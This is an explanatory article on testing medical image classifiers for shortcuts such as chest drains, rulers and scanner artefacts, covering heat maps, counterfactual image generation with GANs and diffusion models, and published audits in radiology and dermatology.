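# Testing medical image classifiers for shortcuts with generated counterfactual images

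## Shortcuts in medical classifiers and the idea of a counterfactual test

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan, like a chest X-ray, and returns a score for each finding it covers, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, so nobody writes down the rule that leads from pixels to score. Developers collect thousands of labeled scans, often with labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its scores agree with the labels. They then measure its accuracy on scans they held out of training. Counterfactual testing is a way to find out what rule the network learned. The tester changes one thing in a real scan, leaves the rest as it was, and compares the classifier's output before and after.

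Training does not fully determine the rule a classifier learns. The procedure responds only to error, so if two features lower the error by the same amount, nothing in it favors one over the other. If the cows in a photo collection nearly always stand on grass, for example, a network can do well by detecting grass. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trace this indifference between features to the basic algorithm by which networks learn.

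A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the developers want the classifier to detect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularized the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, though they used it for a decision rule that works on data resembling the training data and fails elsewhere. Other writers speak of spurious correlations, confounders or Clever Hans behaviour, and Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, argued that this inconsistent terminology was holding the field back. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the idea with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network could use either position or shape to tell them apart.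 It easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer matched shape.

### The chest drain and the hospital's marker

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows clearly on an X-ray. Hospital archives hold many pneumothorax X-rays taken after treatment had begun.

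*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect in an existing network for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network therefore did worse on the cases that matter more clinically, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one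 is usually benign.

The same shortcut can look like a sex bias. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform unequally on men and women. When *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) balanced the data by chest drain, the difference was no longer significant, which suggests that much of the gap came from differences in how often men and women in the data had drains.

In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington audited classifiers that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, published papers mostly described how to build a model without supplying the trained network, so the team built a model representative of dozens of studies and then varied it to produce hundreds. The classifiers had learned a shortcut from the way researchers assembled the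 training data. Early in the pandemic, the positive X-rays typically came from one collection and the negative ones from another, so a network could score very well by recognising an image's source from features such as text markers on the film or the patient's position.

The models kept their high performance on held-out images from the original data, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospital systems, according to the university's Allen School (2021). Models trained on a second dataset from a single region showed a similar drop, although most people would have expected that dataset to be safer. The results depended heavily on the data and little on the network's architecture. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, so they probably harmed the research literature more than patients.

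### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

A hypothetical test set contains 2,000 chest X-rays, 400 of them with a pneumothorax. The counts in this example are invented, but two of the proportions are real. Eighty per cent of the pneumothorax images show a drain, as in the test set of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. One per cent of all the images show a drain but no pneumothorax, the share that *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reported for CANDID-PTX, another chest X-ray dataset. The example compares two classifiers. The "drain rule" reports a pneumothorax whenever there is a drain. The "lung rule" responds to the trapped air and is right 95% of the time, with or without a drain.

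| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumothorax** | 320 images. Drain rule right on 320, lung rule on 304 | 80 images. Drain rule right on 0, lung rule on 76 |
| **No pneumothorax** | 20 images. Drain rule right on 0, lung rule on 19 | 1,580 images. Drain rule right on 1,580, lung rule on 1,501 |

Each classifier is right on 1,900 of 2,000 images, an accuracy of 95%. A larger test set would not separate them, because developers usually make the held-out set by splitting their data at random, which gives it the same proportions as the training set. The two cells where the drain rule fails contain only 100 images in total. In an emergency department where nobody has been treated yet, again with 400 pneumothoraces in 2,000 images, the lung rule still scores 95%. The drain rule misses all 400 pneumothoraces but still scores 80%, because the other 1,600 patients are negative.

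In *MaskMedPaint*, Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) assembled a dataset of skin photographs in which surgical rulers tended to appear beside melanomas. A standard classifier reached an accuracy of 0.930 on held-out images from that source but 0.146 on the target images. That is far below chance, which suggests that rulers in the target images tended to appear beside benign lesions instead. For reference, they also trained a classifier on a larger set with the rulers annotated. It scored 0.742 on the target images but only 0.628 on the source images, so choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have favored the classifier that had learned to rely on rulers.

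The obvious remedy is to score each cell of the table separately, which is well worth doing where the data allow it. But somebody has to know that drains matter and label them, and the cells of interest may be almost empty. The CANDID-PTX test set had just 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax. The labels can also be poor. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested the image encoder of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and report text together. It found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than the one from 2019. But the drain labels for the negative images came from another classifier, and three of the five images checked by eye contained a drain despite being labelled as having none, so the small gap is hard to interpret.

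Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that even a large gap does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut, because the groups may differ in other ways. Drained and undrained patients might differ in the size of the collapse or in how ill they are, and either could make one group easier to classify.

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, study the same failure in other settings, in which a system scores well on the stated objective but has learned something other than what its designers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues linked shortcuts to reward hacking, where a system satisfies its reward function as written but not as intended. Fel and colleagues treat shortcut learning and misalignment as two forms of one problem, an objective that does not specify how to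 solve the task.

### What heat maps show

The most familiar tool for explaining a classifier's decision is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours the pixels of a scan by how much they influenced the output. The simplest kind calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

Heat maps have revealed real shortcuts. In the COVID-19 audit, some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) described a skin-lesion classifier whose maps highlighted the dark corners of the photographs.

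In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how dependable heat maps are by planting shortcuts in the training images. They used hand X-rays that show a child's bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of one age group and trained a network on the result. For other networks, they used stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. Because they knew what each network had learned, they could compare its heat maps with the right answer.

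When the tag was in the image, the maps usually highlighted it. None of the four mapping methods reliably revealed the blur. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in networks that did not use it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a shortcut. If someone inspecting the network looked only at images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had no warning about possible shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty classifiers, whichever kind of explanation they were given. Heat maps did not lead participants who had been warned to reject them either. Those participants did so only when given a method that measures the network's sensitivity to a concept the user has named.

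Heat maps are weak at detecting reliance on blur because they show where a feature is, and some features have no particular location. A scanner's characteristic noise, the contrast setting or a slight blur affects the whole image. The heat map of a classifier that relies on one of these may be bright everywhere, or bright over the lungs, where there is most detail. The second pattern looks much like the map of a classifier that doesn't use a shortcut.

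A shortcut that overlaps the disease causes the opposite problem, because the map highlights the right location but the classifier uses the wrong property. Where a drain crosses the pocket of air, a bright patch on the map is equally consistent with a classifier that relies on the drain and one that relies on the lung. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* warned that a map highlighting the lesion is not enough to conclude that the classifier has learned something clinically meaningful. It considered maps more useful as a warning when they highlight a plainly irrelevant area, which seems about right.

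Diffuse and localised shortcuts can also occur together. In PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, images from one scanner manufacturer may have both their own noise pattern and a letter R in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues measured how MedCLIP's confidence built up from layer to layer but could not tell which of the two the model relied on.

### Changing the image

A more direct approach is to alter the image and measure how the score changes. The crudest version is to black out part of the image. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained classifiers for five chest conditions on PadChest and then covered either the lungs or everything except the lungs. For all five conditions, classifiers trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. Even classifiers trained and tested with a black box over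 the lungs reached an AUC of at least 0.74. In the same experiment on photographs of the retina, glaucoma classifiers did little better than chance with the optic disc covered, which is much closer to what one would hope.

The chest result is alarming, but it should be interpreted with care. Some real signs of disease lie outside the lungs, including an enlarged heart, which is one of the five conditions, and fluid around the lung, which can show beyond the edge of the mask. A half-black X-ray is also unlike anything in the full-image classifiers' training data, so part of any change in score may come from how unusual the image is. The experiment also cannot identify what outside the lungs carried the information.

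A *counterfactual image* avoids most of this. It is a version of a real image with one stated change and, ideally, no others. Erasing the drain from each of the 320 drained pneumothoraces in the table reduces the drain rule's correct answers from 320 to none, while the lung rule's stay at 304. The patient, scanner and disease remain the same, which is impossible in a comparison between groups of patients. Here, an *audit* is a planned test of this kind that examines what a trained classifier relies on without changing the classifier.

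Some edits are easy, such as adding coloured patches or surgical pen marks to skin photographs, which researchers have done to see whether a classifier's confidence changed. Removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray is much harder, because the ribs and lung behind it have to be filled in. This is done with an image *generator*, a model that has learned from a large collection of images what such images look like and can produce new ones or redo part of an existing one. Many recent audits use a *diffusion model*, a generator that learns to remove noise step by step and can therefore turn pure noise into a picture. A *text-conditioned generator* also takes a written description, such as a phrase from a radiology report, and steers the picture towards it. To edit a real scan, the tester typically adds noise to it and then uses the generator to remove the noise under a new description. However,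 like the classifier, the generator learned from hospital archives in which drains appear beside collapsed lungs, so an instruction to remove the collapsed lung (pneumothorax) may remove the drain too.

Counterfactual images can help answer two different questions. One is whether a classifier relies on a named feature, the *target feature*. For example, a tester can remove the pacemaker from a set of scans and measure how much the classifier's score for heart disease changes. Weng and colleagues call the edited images shortcut counterfactuals. Removing the pacemaker from the image doesn't change the diagnosis, so a large change in the score means that the classifier relied on the pacemaker, provided that the edit altered nothing else that matters. (Any alteration beyond the one asked for is a *collateral change*.) The tester can average the change in score over thousands of scans. When Adebayo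 and colleagues planted shortcuts, they used the same logic to confirm that a network had learned the tag. They added the tag to images from other classes and counted the network as faulty only if it then assigned more than 85% of them to the tag's class.

A tester can also start from the output and look for a small, realistic change to the image that turns "disease" into "no disease", then check which features changed. This is called a counterfactual explanation. It differs from an adversarial example, which flips the output without producing a believable image of the other class, often through alterations too faint for a person to see. The main advantage is that the tester doesn't have to suspect a particular shortcut in advance. But someone has to interpret the resulting image. The disease itself should change, a shortcut may change along with it, and another run could reach the same output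 through different changes. Weng and colleagues criticize both heat maps and counterfactual explanations because it takes an expert to identify the shortcut within the highlighted region.

The COVID-19 audit used both approaches. DeGrave and Janizek used a generator to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The altered images typically fooled the classifiers, so the classifiers relied on features the generator had changed. They then swapped the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray by hand, and again found that performance depended on the text markers. They tried the swap because heat maps had already highlighted the text.

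## Finding out which features to suspect

Text on an X-ray is easy to notice and swap. An auditor who has no particular feature in mind, or who suspects something as diffuse as lighting, needs another way to find candidates. In the most thorough attempts so far, researchers use the classifier itself to find them. They train a generator to alter images so that the classifier's output changes, then ask doctors what changed in the pictures.

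### Training a generator against a classifier

Two years after the COVID-19 audit, members of the same group turned to skin cancer. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, adapted an existing technique called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. Its generator takes a photograph *x* and a target score band *c*, and returns an altered photograph *G(x, c)*. There are ten bands, numbered 0 to 9, from classifier scores below 0.1 up to scores above 0.9. The classifier *f* stays fixed while the generator learns to meet three requirements:

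- The altered photograph should look real. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell altered photographs from real ones, and the generator learns to defeat it.
- The classifier's score should land near the middle of the target band, so that *f(G(x, c))* ≈ *c*/10 + 0.05.
- The change should be reversible. If the original photograph fell in band *c*, sending an altered version back to that band should roughly restore it: *G(G(x, c′), c)* ≈ *x*. This keeps the altered version close to the original.

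The original technique gave reversibility a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it step by step to 3, judging by eye when the differences had become large enough to see. The resulting images therefore show a change that a person can describe, rather than the smallest change that would alter the classifier's output.

The team also replaced the discriminator. The older version compared altered photographs with real ones that had received a similar score. Suppose a classifier responds only to dark lesions, and dark lesions in the collection often have a ruler beside them. High-scoring photographs would then often contain rulers, and the older discriminator would push the generator to add them even though the classifier ignores them. The new one compares altered photographs with real photographs of every kind, so adding a ruler helps the generator only if it changes the score. The team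 infers that every feature that differs between the altered images matters to the classifier. That seems a little strong, since training encourages this but can't guarantee it.

For each photograph, the generator makes two versions, one on each side of the classifier's decision threshold. In one example, a phone app called Scanoma scored the original at 0.82, the "benign" version at 0.08 and the "malignant" version at 0.94, with the threshold at 0.50. Experts compare the two versions with each other, not with the original. If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both versions have the blur, so experts don't mistake it for a feature the classifier uses.

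### What two dermatologists saw

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers on distinguishing melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. DeepDerm is a reproduction of a famous academic classifier, trained on the original data. ModelDerm 2018 is an academic model whose later version has European approval. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps, and the team extracted their networks from the Android installation files. The fifth classifier is modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition but uses three networks instead of ninety. Other developers declined to share their trained models.

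The audit used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each of the five classifiers needed a separate generator for each image set, so there were ten generators. The team kept a clinical photograph only if its pairs fell on the correct sides of the threshold for all five classifiers and neither dermatologist saw artefacts in them. Ninety-two photographs passed, and the team used a similar number of dermoscopic images, 100. One pair per image for each classifier made 960 pairs, or 1,920 generated images.

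Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently. Software mixed the pairs from different classifiers and put the "malignant" version on the left or right at random. The dermatologists first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then recorded what differed and in which direction. For the first 100 pairs, they typed whatever they noticed. The team then merged equivalent phrases, such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent", into a list of terms. The dermatologists used this list for the remaining pairs and could still add new terms.

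| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Yes |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Either way, depending on the classifier | Not in diagnostic guidelines, but may indicate sun damage |
| Hair | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in clinical ones | No established use |
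| More pronounced skin texture | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Either way, depending on the classifier | No established use |
| Darker surrounding skin in clinical photographs | Towards melanoma | No established use |

The darkness of the lesion was the most frequent difference across the classifiers and both kinds of image, which is reassuring. ModelDerm was an exception, probably because its developers never trained it on dermoscopic images. The features of the surrounding skin are more worrying, and the classifiers differed on them much more than on the lesion. Scanoma's outputs most closely matched the dermatologists' judgments of which image looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate.

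The team could check these results for pinkness without a generator. They used a program to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and compared each classifier's scores before and after. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's scores towards benign and Scanoma's towards melanoma, as the dermatologists' notes had implied. The dermatologists had noted pinkness most often for the competition model, in 42% of its pairs, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose average score fell by up to 0.17. How often experts notice a feature is therefore a poor measure of how much a classifier relies on it, and the team warns against using it as one. The check is good evidence about pinkness, but the team knew of no reliable way to change most of the other features, such as an irregular pigment network, in isolation.

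The darker surrounding skin is the hardest finding to interpret. It could mean that a classifier scores dark-skinned patients as more likely to have melanoma, or that it responds to dim lighting, and the generator can blend skin tone with lighting. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral thesis with a revised account of the study, describes an attempt to separate the two by changing brightness with a program. The results depended heavily on how the program changed it. A response to lighting would also be a concern for dark-skinned patients, because camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin. But the two explanations call for different repairs, and the audit can't show which is correct.

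The thesis also cites later research that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around harmless moles, so a classifier that responds to brown spots may have picked up a real clue. A pair of images can help establish that a feature affects the classifier's output, but deciding whether that feature is a shortcut takes medical knowledge.

### Changing one feature at a time

When two images differ in several ways at once, the most striking difference can hide the others. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to avoid this with StylEx, a generator based on StyleGAN. StyleGAN builds an image from a long list of numbers, many of which control a single visible property. The method has four steps:

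1. Train a classifier, or take an existing one and freeze it, which Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a plain account of the work, lists as an option.
2. Train StylEx on the same images. It converts a real image into numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The rebuilt image must resemble the original and produce a similar output from the classifier, so faint details survive if the classifier depends on them.
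3. Raise and lower each number in turn and record how the classifier responds. The search ranks the numbers by the share of images in which the output moves by more than 0.15, and drops any number that pushes the output in opposite directions.
4. Show a panel of experts what each of the top-ranked numbers does to a set of example images.

The panel included machine learning engineers, social scientists and either an ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist. The clinician described what changed in the image. The whole panel then discussed why that feature might help the classifier, with prompts to consider causes outside biology, such as how staff operate the equipment or who gets access to care.

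Lang and colleagues applied this to eight tasks. Classifiers predicted cataract, low haemoglobin and poorly controlled blood sugar from photographs of the front of the eye; sex, smoking and high blood pressure from photographs of the retina; and race and the presence of an abnormality from chest X-rays. Some tasks served as a check on the method. For cataract, StylEx found the spoke-like opacities that doctors look for, and for abnormal chest X-rays it found an enlarged left side of the heart.

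It also found that thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin and went with a higher predicted chance that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was partly detecting who wears make-up.

In a subtler case, the blood-sugar classifier predicted a lower chance of poorly controlled blood sugar when the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the iris that becomes more common with age, was thicker. One would expect the opposite, since the blood measure in question tends to rise with age. The panel looked into how the photographs had been collected and found a possible reason. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which refers its sickest patients elsewhere. The older people who remain tend to be healthier, so signs of age could predict good control in these data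 but not elsewhere. Finding this explanation required knowing about the referrals, which a heat map could not have shown.

The explanation is still a hypothesis. StylEx tests whether a feature changes the classifier's output, not why the feature accompanies the label in the data, and Lang and colleagues say that their method does not establish causes. This classifier was also weak, with an AUC of 0.70 against the team's target of about 0.8 or more. The panel could not explain some features. A higher collarbone lowered the predicted chance that a patient was Black, but the panel's first explanation, based on bedside X-rays of hospitalised patients, implied the opposite. The panel also linked exposure, another feature of the chest X-rays, to bedside imaging of sicker patients. The paper reports the direction of this effect inconsistently. In the results, the classifier associated overexposure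 with abnormality, but in the summary it associated underexposure with abnormality.

### Checking suspects against real scans

A generator may draw a feature that is rare in real patients, so it makes sense to look for suspect features in real scans. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (Han, Žigutytė and colleagues, 2023) does this with DiffChest, a diffusion model for chest X-rays with a built-in classifier. DiffChest compresses an X-ray into 512 numbers, *z*. The classifier computes its score for each finding from a weighted sum of these numbers, and the diffusion model can redraw the X-ray from them. To see which features go with a higher score for a finding, the team took an X-ray without that finding, moved *z* in the direction of the classifier's weights *w* for the finding (*z* + 0.3*w*) and redrew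 the image.

One radiologist searched the redrawn images for confounders, features that accompany a finding without being part of it. Some came from treatment, such as drainage tubes, catheters and the wires that close the breastbone after heart surgery. Three other radiologists then looked for the treatment-related features in 303 real X-rays. These features appeared in about 24 of 30 X-rays labelled with heart failure, 12 of 30 with fluid around the lung and 5 of 30 with pneumothorax. The radiologists' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was at least 0.73 for every label. Agreement was generally lower for features that came from the patient's physiology, and only 0.36 for X-rays labelled with lung metastases.

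Han and colleagues consider this proof that DiffChest can identify confounders in the data. The counts show that the features are real, but the study has no comparison group of X-rays without each diagnosis, so it can't show that the features are more common with the diagnosis. The pneumothorax figure, five in 30, is far below the 80% of pneumothorax images that had a drain in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set. If the feature here was also a drain, as seems likely, how strongly to suspect drains may depend on which hospital the images came from. DiffChest also explains only its own classifier, so an auditor would have to adapt the method to test another one.

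### Suspects from text prompts and language models

A text-conditioned image generator can help identify features to suspect, without any classifier. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion on about 170,000 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, each paired with a short description of the patient's age, race, sex and findings. They then edited real X-rays by changing the descriptions, a technique explained in the next section.

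When prompted for an X-ray with no cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the generator shrank the heart and removed the pacemaker, but left other devices in place. The descriptions had mentioned only "support devices", never pacemakers, so the generator had learned a more specific association than the labels contained. A table of label frequencies could not have revealed it. The association makes medical sense, because patients with enlarged hearts often receive pacemakers and long-term pacing can itself enlarge the heart. But patients also need pacemakers for conditions that no X-ray shows, so shrinking the heart shouldn't remove the pacemaker.

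This is a good lead for an auditor of a cardiomegaly classifier, but only a lead, because it concerns what the generator learned from MIMIC-CXR. A classifier trained on the same images could have learned the same association, but may not have. The paper demonstrates the effect with example images and doesn't count how often it occurs. Kumar and colleagues caution that such edits may reflect spurious correlations. The generator's collateral changes make it useful for finding features to suspect, but risky for testing them.

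Language models can suggest features with less effort. For one class, such as pneumothorax, *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) averages the classifier's internal activations over the images it classified correctly and over those it misclassified. It maps both averages into a space shared by X-rays and report text, then subtracts the second from the first. The difference represents what the misclassified images lack. *LADDER* retrieves the 100 report sentences closest to that difference and gives them, without the images, to GPT-4o, which proposes features that might explain the errors. It then checks whether the classifier makes more errors on images that lack each feature.

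For a pneumothorax classifier trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health, the retrieved sentences repeatedly mentioned chest tubes, and the method identified this familiar shortcut. The sentences came from another hospital's reports, so an auditor doesn't need a report for each image. Ghosh and colleagues put the language model's total cost at about $28.

Chest tubes are an easy test, though, because they are the best-known shortcut in the field and GPT-4o had probably read about them. The method also doesn't edit the images, so it is open to Weng and colleagues' objection that groups of patients can differ in more than one way. It also can't determine whether a feature counts as a shortcut. Ghosh and colleagues treat calcifications in mammograms as one, but clusters of tiny calcifications can be a sign of breast cancer, and DeGrave describes detection software from 1998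 whose developers programmed it to look for them.

*UNMASK* (2026) both proposes suspect features and edits inputs, but for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns that recur without being logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, it also writes a true-or-false expression that a computer can run on any input. Another language model later produces the counterfactual edits. This is harder with scans, because no short expression can detect a drain in an X-ray. An auditor would need a trained detector for each proposed feature, and that detector would make its own mistakes.

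### Open discovery or a fixed list

Alternatively, researchers can list the suspect features in advance. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026), for example, lets the user specify which disease to add to a chest X-ray. Testing a fixed list takes much less work. Once a tool can make an edit, a computer can apply it to thousands of scans and record the classifier's scores, and the same edited scans can be used to test other classifiers.

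Open discovery must be repeated for each classifier. DeGrave and colleagues needed between a week and a month to train a single generator on one graphics card, so ten generators took at least ten weeks of computing. The dermatologists took about half an hour for every 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours each for all 960. Newer methods reduce the computing, but someone still has to look at the results. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) steers a diffusion model for retinal images with the classifier's gradients, which show which small changes to an image would change the classifier's output. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses ready-made generators instead of training one for each task. Its medical test used tissue images with a planted shortcut, in which the malignant samples came from one hospital and the benign ones from another.

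Open discovery costs more, but it can find features that few people would have thought to check, such as eyeliner or a ring around the iris when a classifier predicts a blood test result. It can also miss features. DeGrave notes that generators like those his team used have trouble making large changes of shape, so they may rarely alter the size of a lesion even if the classifier depends on it. Features that are rare in the images, such as sutures, will seldom appear. The method also treats features separately, so it gives no information about combinations, such as hair that matters only when the lighting is poor.

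Experts may also miss features or be unable to describe them. Classifiers can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists struggle to do, so some of the features classifiers use may have no name in medicine. Lang and colleagues found that some changes were plainly visible in the animations, but their specialists couldn't describe or explain them. DeGrave and colleagues point out that experts may overlook a faint change that has a large effect on the classifier's output. The two dermatologists in their study usually agreed on whether a feature mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared.

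A fixed list can include features that nobody can see. For example, an auditor who knows from the file headers which scanner took each image can list the scanner without being able to recognise its noise. Ghosh and colleagues also gave their language model this kind of information, and it identified a header field that records whether low pixel values stand for black or white, which no dermatologist or radiologist would find by comparing pictures.

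It therefore makes sense to use both methods. The file headers and known shortcuts come first because they are quick to check, and open discovery can follow where the stakes justify a few days of specialists' time. Finding nothing with either method would not rule out a shortcut. Each suspected feature then needs its own counterfactual test. A short program was enough for the pink tint, but removing a pacemaker from an image requires a generator.

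## Editing a real scan with a text prompt

Most recent tools for editing real scans use diffusion models. They differ mainly in how the user specifies the change and how strictly they preserve the rest of the scan.

### How a diffusion model works

Training begins by spoiling images. The training program takes a scan *x*₀, picks a step *t* between 1 and *T* (often 1,000), and mixes in random noise:

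*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · *ε*

Here *x*ₜ is the noisy image at step *t*, and *ε* is an image of noise, with each value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number ᾱₜ sets how much of the scan is left, and falls on a fixed schedule from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. For example, when ᾱₜ is 0.64, the noisy image is 0.8 times the scan plus 0.6 times the noise.

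A neural network *f* receives *x*ₜ, the step *t* and a condition *c*, such as a sentence from the radiologist's report, and estimates the noise *ε*. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between *ε* and *f*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*) over many scans, steps and samples of noise.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, *x*_T, and works backwards. At each step the network estimates the noise, *ε̂*, and the program uses this to estimate the clean image as (*x*ₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · *ε̂*) / √ᾱₜ. It then mixes that image estimate with slightly less noise than before to get *x*ₜ₋₁, and repeats. The DDPM version of this procedure adds a little fresh noise at every step. The DDIM version adds none, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image.

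Generators often follow a prompt too weakly, and guidance corrects this. During training, the developers leave out the text for some of the images, so that the network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. When generating, it does both at every step, and the program combines the two estimates:

*ε̂* = *ε*_uncond + *w* · (*ε*_cond − *ε*_uncond)

The estimate without the prompt is *ε*_uncond, the estimate with it is *ε*_cond, and *w* is the guidance weight. With a weight of 0, the prompt has no effect. A weight of 1 gives the prompted estimate, and a higher weight exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If the two estimates for one pixel are 0.20 and 0.25, a weight of 15 gives 0.20 + 15 × 0.05 = 0.95. A high weight helps remove a disease completely, but it also amplifies anything else the generator associates with the prompt.

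Most of these models edit a compressed version of the image. A separate network, an autoencoder, compresses the image before the edit and expands it afterwards. The one that Pérez-García and colleagues used for RadEdit turns a 512 × 512 X-ray into a 64 × 64 grid. Because the whole image passes through the autoencoder, including the parts that nobody meant to change, small lettering or thin lines can degrade even when the edit itself goes well.

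### Adding noise and removing it again

The simplest way to edit a scan is to add noise to it, then remove the noise under a new prompt. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method and used it for tasks such as turning rough strokes of colour into a realistic picture. It needs no additional training.

The main setting is the strength, the fraction of the noise schedule that the program applies. With 1,000 steps and a strength of 0.4, it adds noise up to step 400 and then denoises. A low strength leaves the scan almost unchanged, including the disease the user wanted to remove, while a high strength removes the disease but also most of what identified the patient. Meng and colleagues describe this as a balance between realism and faithfulness to the input.

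The balance is hard to strike for medical scans because noise hides fine detail before it hides large shapes. Enough noise to let the generator shrink an enlarged heart may also erase the thin lines of a chest drain and the small vessels in the lung, so the generator has to replace them with new ones. The strength applies to the whole image, so the user cannot lower it only around the drain to preserve it. The added noise is also random, so two runs with the same prompt can produce different lungs.

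### Recovering the noise behind an image

Inversion replaces the random noise with noise computed from the scan. Because DDIM is deterministic, a program can run it in reverse, from the scan to the noise that would have produced it. Generating from that noise should return the original scan if the caption is the same, or the scan with the described change if the caption is edited.

In practice the recovery is approximate. Going backwards from *x*ₜ₋₁ to *x*ₜ requires the network's noise estimate for *x*ₜ, which the program doesn't have yet, so it uses the estimate for *x*ₜ₋₁ instead. The errors add up over the steps, and a high guidance weight makes them larger.

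Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, built an automated test for photograph classifiers on this idea. It works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model rewrites the caption, changing only the subject, the object, the background, an adjective or the medium (a photograph becomes a painting, for instance). The team fine-tuned a small language model for this on about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5. A filter discards rewrites that touch the thing the classifier is supposed to recognise.
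3. The program inverts the photograph under its original caption. To limit the accumulated errors, it also adjusts the numbers that stand for the empty prompt, step by step, until guided generation retraces the path of the inversion.
4. The generator redraws the photograph under the new caption. For some of the steps, the program copies over the original's attention maps, which link parts of the picture to words and to each other, and this holds the layout in place.
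5. The program tries several values for the share of steps with copied maps. It keeps an image only if the picture changed in the same direction as the caption, according to CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space.

This approach is appealing because changing one thing in a sentence is much easier than changing one thing in a picture. But a precise change to the caption doesn't guarantee a precise change to the image. Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited photographs, giving an average of 4.5 out of 5 for limiting the changes to relevant ones and 3.7 for carrying out the edit. Prabhu and colleagues also note that some changes are hard to put into words, which matters for features like scanner noise.

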